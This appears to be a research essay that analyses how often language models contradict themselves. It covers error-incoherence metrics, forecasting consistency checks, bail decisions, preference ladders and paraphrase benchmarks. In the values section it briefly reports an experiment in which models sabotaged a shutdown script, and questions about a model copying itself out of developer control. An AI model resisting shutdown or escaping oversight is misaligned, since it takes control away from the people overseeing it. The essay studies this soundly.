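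| 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 1.10 | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows contradict themselves equally often, yet they have very different scores. The last row looks like random guessing, and it scores lower than the first row, where the model is nearly always right. (The score in the last row is below 1 because the central answer of a three-way tie is split between the options, which leaves a little bias.)

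The same problem arises without the logarithm. Hägele and colleagues also calculated error-incoherence with the Brier score and report that the results look similar. With single-letter answers, the Brier version gives 0.89 for the first row, 0.11 for the second and 0.50 for the last, so a nearly correct model still scores much higher than one that guesses. But the variance term in the Brier version is a sensible measure of contradiction when used without the division, because it equals the probability that two randomly drawn samples disagree.

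### The re-measurement

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: answer entropy, the flip rate, self-disagreement (how often two sampled answers to the same question differ) and the lapse rate (how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right). Only the lapse rate requires an answer key. For each family, they took the hardest fifth of MMLU questions to be those on which its largest model had reasoned longest. On these questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, while error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures were also lower for the largest model in every family on GPQA, both on its hardest fifth and on the whole test.

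This is good evidence that growth reduces contradictions on hard questions, at least within these families. The comparison covers only the smallest and largest models, so the decline may not have been steady across the sizes between them. The questions also come from tests with known answers, unlike many of the 175 questions that Graham and colleagues asked chat models.

### An example with ten questions

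An invented example shows how scatter can fall while its share of the error rises. Suppose a weak and a strong model each answer the same ten questions many times. The weak model gets four wrong in the same way on every attempt and answers the other six correctly half the time. The strong model gets one wrong on every attempt and answers the other nine correctly 80% of the time. The table leaves out the factor L because it cancels.

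| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 72% |
| Error | 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 | 1 × 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Bias | 4 | 1 |
| Variance | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Average flip rate | 30% | 18% |
| Error-incoherence | 3/7 ≈ 43% | 1.8/2.8 ≈ 64% |

The strong model contradicts itself less, with scatter down from 3 to 1.8. But bias fell even further, from 4 to 1, so scatter now makes up most of the error. Hägele and colleagues would correctly report that error-incoherence rose from 43% to 64%, and Graham and colleagues would correctly report that the flip rate fell from 30% to 18%.

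Error-incoherence can rise even when variance doesn't change. Suppose the weak model learns to correctly answer three of the four questions it always gets wrong, and nothing else about it changes. Its variance is still 3, but its total error falls from 7 to 4, so its error-incoherence rises from 43% to 75%. Questions that a model always gets wrong add to its error but not to its variance, so a model that learns to answer them looks more incoherent even though it contradicts itself as often as before.

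Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the trend that Hägele and colleagues reported. It could, but the effect also depends on which questions the models learned. If the strong model had improved only on the six questions that the weak model sometimes got right, its variance would be 1.2 and its error 5.2, so error-incoherence would have fallen to 23%. Something like this may have happened in the easy groups of MMLU, where variance fell faster than bias.

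### Earlier criticism and the replies

The debate over what the measure means began before Graham and colleagues published their argument. In February 2026, the LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3, for instance, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thought the increases in Qwen3 looked like noise.

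RobertM also pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of about 99.9%, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. The formula gives a nearly perfect model a very high incoherence score if its rare mistakes are random, and the table of nine answers shows the same weakness.

One member of the original team agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The team later revised the paper and the accompanying post, renaming the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

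Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the findings by explaining that the measure describes the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. In his view, AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to change how it divides into bias and variance, so researchers need to study that division separately. He concluded from the experiments that more intelligent models do not consistently make less incoherent errors on the same tasks.

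Hägele and colleagues state in their revised post that both bias and variance drop as models grow, and that they care mainly about what the errors look like, not how often they occur. This leaves little disagreement about the data. They do not appear to have published a reply to the re-measurement by Graham and colleagues, but they had already accepted in earlier answers that a model can make fewer errors while variance accounts for a larger share of them.

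That defence works if error-incoherence is used to describe the errors that remain. Someone who wants to know whether a future system will fail consistently or erratically needs to know what its errors consist of, which a flip rate doesn't measure. But the defence doesn't support the claim that larger models are "more incoherent" in the ordinary sense. By every measure, the largest models in these families contradicted themselves less often than the smallest.

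Error-incoherence also doesn't measure the share of errors that a consistency check would catch. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine samples has an error-incoherence of only 0.125, but a tester who sees all nine knows that something is wrong because they disagree. Resampling completely misses only self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

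### Do contradictions fall more slowly on hard questions?

As models grow, they can contradict themselves less often on hard questions even while those questions make up a larger share of the contradictions that remain. This happens if the flip rate falls proportionally faster on easy questions than on hard ones. If it falls by the same proportion on both, the share stays the same.

Neither paper reports this comparison directly. Graham and colleagues report that contradictions fell on the hardest fifth of questions, but not whether they fell more slowly there than on the easiest fifth. Hägele and colleagues report the share of GPQA questions on which a model changed its answer at least once, broken down by human ratings of difficulty. This measure is too coarse for the comparison because, with 30 samples, a question with a flip rate of 5% has about a 79% chance of showing at least one change,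 so it would usually count the same as a question with a flip rate of 50%.

Together, the two papers answer the question indirectly. Hägele and colleagues plotted variance against model size on logarithmic scales and found that the lines were much flatter for harder questions, on both MMLU and GPQA. The approximations by Graham and colleagues imply that for single-letter answers, variance is the flip rate multiplied by 27.6. Multiplying by a constant moves a line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so if variance fell more slowly on hard questions, the flip rate must have too.

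To see how much the slopes could matter, suppose the flip rate is proportional to N^−0.5 on easy questions and N^−0.2 on hard ones, where N is the number of parameters and the exponents are invented. A model 16 times as large would have a quarter as many contradictions on easy questions, but 57% as many on hard ones. Contradictions would become rarer on both kinds of question, as Graham and colleagues found on the hard ones, but a growing share of those that remained would be on hard questions.

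The ten-question example suggests why this might happen. The six questions that the weak model sometimes got right are probably easier than the four that it always got wrong. As the model became stronger, scatter fell from 3 to 1.2 on those six but rose from 0 to 0.6 on the other four, because the strong model could now answer three of them correctly, though not reliably.

As a model slowly learns to answer a question, it can go from always giving the same wrong answer, to giving answers that vary, to always being right. Contradictions appear only in the middle stage, which stronger models reach on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this pattern, in which variance rose with model size before eventually falling. Some questions may not follow the pattern, because a weak model may guess at random when it doesn't understand a question, and its answers would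 then vary from the start.

If this explanation is right, some new contradictions are a sign of progress. On those three questions, resampling alone could not reveal the weak model's errors. The strong model makes fewer errors, and resampling it now shows that some of its answers are wrong.

### Hard for which model?

This indirect evidence for concentration has a serious problem. Both papers define hard questions as those on which the largest model in a family reasoned longest, but long reasoning is associated with scatter even when the question stays the same. This definition may therefore select questions on which that particular model happened to give inconsistent answers.

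This alone could make contradictions look concentrated on hard questions. Imagine 100 equally difficult questions. A small model contradicts itself on 40 of them and a large model on 20, and the two sets are unrelated. Suppose the large model reasons longest on those 20 questions. If difficulty is measured by the length of its reasoning, they become the "hardest" fifth. The table shows what a researcher would find.

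| | "Hardest" 20 questions | Other 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model contradicts itself | about 8 | about 32 |
| Large model contradicts itself | 20 | 0 |

Contradictions seem to have more than doubled on hard questions and vanished from easy ones, although all the questions were equally hard. The real data can't be this extreme. Hägele and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of different sizes tend to reason longer about the same questions, and that all of them are less accurate on those questions. Sorting questions by how long the largest model reasons must therefore partly sort them by difficulty. But it could still exaggerate the difference between the slopes, and neither paper measures by how much.

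The same problem makes the finding by Graham and colleagues more convincing. The largest model contradicted itself less than the smallest in all three families, even though sorting by the largest model's reasoning probably selects questions on which that model is unusually scattered, which would bias the comparison against this result.

The comparison is also limited to multiple-choice questions. A model that is uncertain between two explanations must give one letter, and that letter may vary even if the model would describe the same uncertainty every time in a free answer. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem with the commercial models by asking for a probability for each option, but the comparisons between model sizes used single letters. Some of the variation in answers to hard questions may therefore reflect consistent uncertainty that the format made look like contradiction.

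Researchers could run a better test without collecting new answers. Hägele and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to reason longer about the same questions, so researchers could sort the GPQA questions into five groups by the length of o4-mini's reasoning. They could then compare how fast the flip rates of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 fall in each group as the models grow. Because o4-mini belongs to none of these families, random variation in the largest Qwen3 model would no longer affect which questions count as hard. If the flip rates still fell more slowly in the hardest group, the evidence that contradictions concentrate on hard questions would be much stronger.

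## Do contradictions gather where no answer key exists?

MMLU and GPQA have answer keys, so they can't show whether contradictions are concentrated where no key exists. Forecasting, law and questions of value offer better evidence, because forecasting and law often lack a trusted answer and questions of value may have no correct answer.

All three fields lack an answer key, but that is not enough to make models contradict themselves often. A recent model still gives many contradictory forecasts, but even GPT-3.5-turbo made fairly consistent bail decisions, and current chat models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions about values.

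### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The oldest forecasting results are from 2023 and cover models that are now several generations old. Besides negation and Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues tested consistency under paraphrasing and what they call monotonicity. For monotonicity, they asked for forecasts of the same quantity in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, choosing quantities that can only move one way. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, for example, and the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

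| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 4.8 |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | 2.6 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1.2 |

If each check had been run equally often, violations of Bayes' rule, the most complex relation tested, would have made up 35% of GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations and 60% of GPT-4's. Few of the contradictions were random. The researchers asked the models exactly the same question four times and found that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

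The Bayes' rule result is still tentative because the sample is small and the whole improvement is a drop from 35 violations to 30. The square root in the Bayes score also makes the improvement look smaller. The average score fell from 0.28 to 0.25, which corresponds to a gap roughly 20% smaller, while the average negation gap fell by about 70%. GPT-4 therefore still improved much less on Bayes' rule than on negation, but the size of the difference depends on the scale.

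### Measuring contradictions by the profit from betting

Paleka and colleagues score all their checks on one scale, by how much a trader could earn from a forecaster's contradictions. They imagine a market maker who starts from the forecaster's probabilities and lets traders move them. A trader who moves the probability of an event from a to b earns ln(b/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. A trader can guarantee a profit exactly when the forecasts break the rules of probability, and the arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

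Take the forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. The trader moves both numbers to 50%. If the bill passes, the trader loses 0.182 dollars on the first question and earns 0.223 on the second, for a profit of 0.041. If the bill fails, the two amounts swap and the profit is the same. For any forecast p that an event happens and q that it doesn't, the guaranteed profit is

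−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

With p = q = 0.6, the two roots add up to 0.980, which again gives a profit of 0.041. If q = 1 − p, the roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when forecasts allow a profit of at least 0.01, which is about the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60% that should total 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss that total by the same ten points but allow a profit of 0.057. The metric treats this contradiction as more than five times as serious because it penalizes errors near 0 or 100% more heavily.

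The researchers applied ten checks to questions from prediction markets and questions written from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The table shows how often o1-mini violated each check and how strongly the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means that forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate. Each cell gives the market questions first and the news questions second.

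| Check | What must hold | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
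| Or | P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

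On this common scale, complex relations aren't violated more often than simple ones. On market questions, o1-mini violated negation nearly twice as often as the check that chains three probabilities together, and on news questions the rates were about equal. These rates come from one model, so they can't show which contradictions shrank fastest. But if contradictions generally persisted in complex relations, a model as strong as o1-mini should have failed those checks more often than negation. The 2023 pattern may be specific to GPT-4 or to the scale that Fluri and colleagues used.

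The conditional checks, Cond and CondCond, predict accuracy well on both sets of questions, whereas the negation check predicts it moderately on one set and not at all on the other. General ability explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models' error rates on MMLU correlated at only 0.55 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested too few forecasters to be sure that stronger ones will follow the same trend.

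### Removing contradictions one check at a time

If contradictions are a sign of inaccuracy, removing them might make a forecaster more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks an ordinary model to forecast both. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that an arbitrage trader would move the market to, and returns the one for the original question. If the model gives 60% for both a question and its negation, ArbitrageForecaster returns 50%. The program can also run on its own output, and the researchers nested it up to four levels deep.

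ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check it uses. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the first question, ArbitrageForecaster compares it with the second and answers about 55%. When asked the second, it makes the comparison with the third and answers about 65%.

In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, especially negation, and each further round helped. But it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

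Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly. A developer who trains a model to pass a known list of checks could therefore concentrate contradictions artificially, by removing them only from the relations on the list.

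### Forecasts by GPT-5.1

Newer AI forecasters still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool limited to news published before each question's release and tested it on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. They used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 built from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices.

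For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negation and, where possible, a partition, meaning a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The forecasts in a partition should add up to 100%. Claude also wrote chains of increasingly general events, whose probabilities should never fall from one event to the next. Another model filtered out faulty sets, and the researchers found no errors in the 150 approved sets they checked.

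The table shows the average squared difference between the sum of the forecasts and 100%. The figure in brackets is its square root, which is in percentage points but still gives extra weight to large misses.

| Check | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.077 (28 points) | 0.016 (13 points) |
| Partition | 0.120 (35 points) | 0.328 (57 points) |

Neither kind of question had more contradictions overall. The negation error was almost five times as large on market questions, but the partition error was almost three times as large on dataset questions. The contradictions also don't simply follow accuracy, since GPT-5.1 had a slightly better Brier score on market questions, where its negation error was larger.

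Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten independent runs of each forecast, which reduced the squared negation error by 76% but the partition error by only 21%. Averaging ten runs should remove nine tenths of the error caused by random variation between runs and none of the error that is the same in every run. Random variation therefore accounts for roughly 85% of the negation error (76/90) and 24% of the partition error (21/90). Asking GPT-5.1 the same question again would expose most of the negation error, but about three quarters of the partition error would recur on every run, and only a logical check would reveal it.

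One possible reason is that forecasts in a partition share a bias that adds up. If a model gives each of five equally likely outcomes 28% instead of 20%, the total is 140%. Hedging towards 50% would inflate the total in this way, but its effect would cancel out between a question and its negation. Hedging can't fully explain the pattern, though, because when Yuan and colleagues moved all the forecasts further from 50%, a combined measure of negation and partition violations got 28% worse.

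GPT-5.1 can follow the rules when it sees the related questions together. Yuan and colleagues showed it each set of questions with its earlier forecasts and the relations that had to hold. It removed every violation, but its Brier score got 4% worse. Seeing related questions together might also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the Prophet Arena forecasting benchmark, reports excellent consistency for most models. Its checks compare outcomes of a single event, such as whether bitcoin will end the year above $200,000 or above $220,000.

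Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by training a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts on all the related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and issue corrected forecasts. Consistency violations fell by 83–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%.

The greater consistency probably didn't cause the greater accuracy, even though this looks like the success that ArbitrageForecaster failed to achieve. A version trained without any penalty for contradictions improved the Brier score by 9.7%, while reducing the combined negation and partition violations by only 52%. A version without access to the reasoning reduced those violations by 82% but improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The researchers also tested the same three relations they had trained on, so it's unclear whether consistency would carry over to others.

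### Consistent and inconsistent legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran two experiments in law, with very different results. One used a classifier that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The court has ruled on these cases, so they have official answers. But national courts had heard them first, which suggests that the right answer was often far from obvious.

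The researchers paraphrased one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the decision changed only in some cases where the classifier had put the chance of a violation close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight reversed half of the decisions that had found no violation and 7% of those that had found one. As in chess, a guided search found many more contradictions than a random one.

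In the other experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. They then made ten altered versions of each record by changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the current charge. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Bail decisions lack a complete answer key, just as forecasts do. Yet the same model produced a paradox in 5% of bail cases and strongly violated the four forecasting checks 31% to 69% of the time. Fluri and colleagues suggest that it was more consistent on bail because each suspect's file contains only a few simple facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. That rule could still be a bad one, since even refusing bail to everyone would never produce a paradox.

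The two rates aren't strictly comparable. On bail, the model could answer only yes, no or undecided, which hides small shifts in its judgment. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing fails the negation check, but would pass it if the only possible answers were yes and no.

### Values, ambiguity and indifference

On questions of value, a model can give conflicting answers without being confused. Graham and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an experiment in which models were told to allow shutdown and then worked through a series of problems. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Other researchers later showed that most of the resistance disappeared when the instructions said shutdown took priority over finishing the work. The models had apparently resolved two conflicting instructions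 differently on different attempts.

Indifference can have the same effect, because a trivial cue, such as a word's associations, may decide a forced choice. At worst, the model's answers split evenly between two options, for a flip rate of 50%. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether surveys measure stable values in language models. According to Graham and colleagues, when that team added a neutral option to a set of forced choices, GPT-4o picked it every time. Some of the earlier variation may have come from the lack of a neutral option.

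Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions to try to rule out both explanations. The questions are short, have high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, and let models reply in their own words. One is whether it is acceptable to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner. Others concern medical or legal risks, or what a model would do if it could copy itself out of its developers' control. A model that finds a question unclear and points this out every time counts as consistent.

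The 16 chat models each answered every question 20 times, and their average answer entropy was 0.06. When 19 answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.20, so a model would average 0.06 if it gave one differing answer on 30% of the questions and none on the rest.

How often a model contradicts itself on these questions depends heavily on its training. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow material. One version, trained to write insecure code, had an average entropy of 0.89 on the same questions, about 15 times as high. It had also become worse at mathematics, but other versions contradicted themselves more than ordinary chat models without becoming worse at it. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the narrow training data of two versions, the extra contradictions disappeared.

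However, Graham and colleagues admit that the questions they consider clear-cut are largely those developers already train chat models to answer. The lost wallet question has no official answer key, but every developer wants the same answer to it. The low scores therefore provide little evidence about questions on which developers have no agreed answer to teach.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

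Two studies of models' preferences reach opposite conclusions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, could explain the choices. They concluded that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from that study and varied how good or bad each outcome was. If a model prefers a new village clinic to some other outcome, it should also prefer a well-equipped clinic to that outcome. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best. They had models choose between every version and each of the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes the comparison with an unrelated statement if it never chooses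 a better version over that statement less often than a worse one.

On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show no steady improvement with scale:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. However, an open model called GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. The models could identify the better versions. When Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 without reasoning compare the versions of a statement directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time.

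The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they set different standards. In the later one, the models' choices generally rose with the quality of the outcome, and a rising curve fitted them very well. But a ladder fails if even one of its seven steps is a small dip, such as from 50% to 48%. A utility function can describe most of a model's choices well even if many ladders contain such a dip.

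Indifference could also explain some of the failures, since the models had to answer A or B. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models usually chose decisively, picking the same side nearly every time. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had set the models to minimise random sampling, so even a choice that depended on a trivial cue would come out the same way almost every time.

Ajayi and colleagues also compared failures across subjects. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, compared with 68% for life and species. Reasoning raised the rate for life and species to 89% but barely changed the other two. They argue that the models' training data contains real disagreement about religion and personal freedom, and that the models have reproduced it.

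This is the most direct evidence here that contradictions gather where people have no agreed answer, but there is very little of it. After the researchers removed faulty ladders, only one about religion and three about personal freedom remained, so one odd statement could explain the whole result on religion. People also disagree widely about global politics, yet GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning passed 86% of its comparisons on that subject.

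### Missing answers or harder questions?

None of these studies separates the effect of a missing answer key from the effect of difficulty. Forecasting questions lack an answer key, but they are also uncertain, and that uncertainty may cause the contradictions. Contested moral questions are often difficult too, and many are ambiguous.

A missing answer key can't cause contradictions by itself. When a bill passes, a model's forecasts about it can be graded, but any contradictions among the forecasts it made a month earlier remain. The lack of an answer key could matter only through something that goes with it. For example, developers may have had less material to train on, or informed people may disagree about the question.

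The easy cases suggest that uncertainty matters more than the lack of an answer key. The earlier question about India's population in 2040 has no answer key yet, but a model will probably say yes every time. GPT-3.5-turbo was fairly consistent on bail, where there were few facts. Graham and colleagues also asked the same chat models 20 short, mostly factual questions, each in three framings, and every model's average entropy stayed below 0.08. That is close to the 0.06 on the main set, where many questions have no official answer. The researchers chose clear questions for both sets, and on these the lack of an answer key made little visible difference.

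A fair test would compare questions on which a model is equally unsure. Researchers could ask it for probabilities about obscure facts that can be looked up and future events that can't be checked yet. They could then pair each fact with an event to which the model gave the same probability, such as 60%, and measure how far its probability for each negation is from the consistent answer, 40% in this case. If the gaps were larger for future events, uncertainty alone couldn't explain the difference.

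## Which subjects and kinds of question draw contradictions from recent models?

On tests with answer keys, contradictions have declined much faster in mathematics than on factual questions. Most of the difference seems to come from how well models have mastered each subject, because at similar accuracy they were at least as inconsistent in mathematics as on factual questions. In logic, one recent model's failures are concentrated in a single kind of question, which varies with how long the model reasons.

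### Facts and mathematics

The paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues covers two factual tests and two mathematical ones. SimpleQA contains questions about short, often obscure facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

The table gives two percentages for each test, separated by a slash. The first is the mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the majority result across the wordings. The second is the disagreement rate, the share where the rewordings produced at least two different results. The Qwen3 models answered without a reasoning step.

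| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8 / 39.8 | 16.5 / 30.8 | 12.7 / 31.7 | 17.2 / 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 / 29.7 | 9.1 / 21.0 | 3.1 / 15.1 | 4.9 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.1 / 8.2 | 21.9 / 41.1 | 17.7 / 47.6 | 23.3 / 27.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.8 / 47.2 | 23.1 / 39.2 | 11.4 / 31.7 | 11.9 / 21.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.3 / 43.1 | 19.0 / 47.4 | 5.7 / 23.1 | 7.3 / 14.6 |
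| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 / 35.6 | 15.7 / 31.4 | 4.8 / 20.8 | 8.4 / 9.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.3 / 38.5 | 11.7 / 26.0 | 3.3 / 17.2 | 5.6 / 6.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0 / 35.5 | 13.7 / 25.8 | 4.1 / 16.5 | 6.2 / 12.3 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the mismatch rate fell by a factor of 1.6 on SimpleQA and 1.8 on TruthfulQA, but by 4.1 on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH-500. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, it fell by a factor of 1.6 on TruthfulQA and about 4 on both math tests. It rose on SimpleQA because the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions, so its result could rarely change.

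These models are no longer the strongest. GPT-4.1 was the most capable OpenAI model in the study, and better ones have appeared since.

### What the grades hide

Some mismatches on the factual tests only mean that the model declined to answer one of the wordings. Faghih and colleagues also report how often the majority result turned a correct original answer into a failure, and how often the reverse happened. Together, these figures give the share of questions that moved into or out of "correct":

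| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 5.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 2.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 14.3% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| GSM8K | 12.7% | 3.1% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| MATH-500 | 17.2% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 6.2% |

About three quarters of GPT-3.5's mismatches on SimpleQA were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Excluding these switches removes the apparent improvement on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 switched to or from a correct answer more often than GPT-3.5, partly because it could answer more of the questions. In Qwen3, the rate of switches to or from a correct answer rose slightly on TruthfulQA but fell to about a quarter in mathematics.

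When a model gives two different wrong answers to the same question, both are graded wrong, so comparing grades misses the contradiction. The researchers scored the mathematical tests both by grade and by actual answer, which shows how many contradictions are missed this way. On MATH-500, GPT-3.5's grades differed between two randomly chosen wordings of a question 13% of the time, but its answers differed 35% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3% and 5%. Comparing grades therefore missed far more of the weaker model's contradictions, and made the improvement look about fourfold when it was closer to sevenfold.

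The published results don't allow the same correction for SimpleQA, because they don't compare the wrong answers with each other. GPT-4.1-mini got 80% of the original SimpleQA questions wrong, yet its mismatch rate was only 6.9%. It may have repeated the same wrong answers or given a new one for each wording. The study therefore doesn't show how often models contradict themselves on obscure facts, where they are least accurate.

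Reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3 32B's mismatch rate on three of the four tests: from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500. On SimpleQA the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, but the share of questions that switched between correct and not correct stayed at about 2%. A model can work out a sum by reasoning for longer, but usually not an obscure fact it never learned.

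### Comparing subjects at similar accuracy

Models at GPT-4.1's level make few mistakes on the mathematical tests but far more on the factual ones. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the original questions correctly on both GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 76% on TruthfulQA and 38% on SimpleQA. A model that is nearly always right has few chances to contradict itself on any subject.

Comparing results with similar accuracy is fairer. When models answered between 75% and 82% of the original questions correctly, their answers became correct or stopped being correct on 7–8% of questions in TruthfulQA (three results) and 8–14% in the mathematical tests (six results). When they answered between 44% and 54% correctly, the shares were 12–14% on TruthfulQA and 17–22% on MATH-500.

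These results show no sign that models contradict themselves more on facts than on mathematics when their accuracy is similar. If anything, the models were more consistent on facts, but this is uncertain because wrong answers were merged and the MATH-500 sample was small (152 questions). Contradictions probably declined at different rates because models learned some subjects faster than others. If so, contradictions on factual questions should also become rarer as models learn more of the facts.

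### Errors in the test itself

Oddly, GPT-4.1 disagreed with itself about twice as often on primary-school word problems (GSM8K) as on competition problems. But the 15% disagreement rate reported for GSM8K is unreliable, because other results in the same paper imply a rate of 9% or 27%.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K rewordings agreed with the automatic check for equal meaning 92.4% of the time. Each problem had about eight rewordings, so even a small share of faulty ones could affect many problems.

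Faghih and colleagues tested this by keeping only the GSM8K rewordings that GPT-5 also judged equivalent. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate hardly changed, at 12.8%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. GPT-3.5's rate was 4.1 times GPT-4.1's before the stricter filter and 6.4 times after it.

Faulty questions are a bigger problem in tests of strong models than of weak ones, because strong models make fewer mistakes of their own. A few bad rewordings barely affect a weak model's results, but they can account for a third or more of a strong model's apparent contradictions. Before concluding that a strong model's contradictions are concentrated in one subject or kind of question, a tester needs to check that the faulty questions aren't concentrated there too.

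### Logical operations

Gu and Chen offer a more recent comparison by kind of question. They ran GPT-5.4 on their whole benchmark twice, once with its reasoning setting off and once on high. Each category has 50 families, and each family is a question with its four rewordings. The table shows how many families in each category contained at least one wrong answer.

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
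|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("it is not the case that it is not true…") | 25 | 3 |
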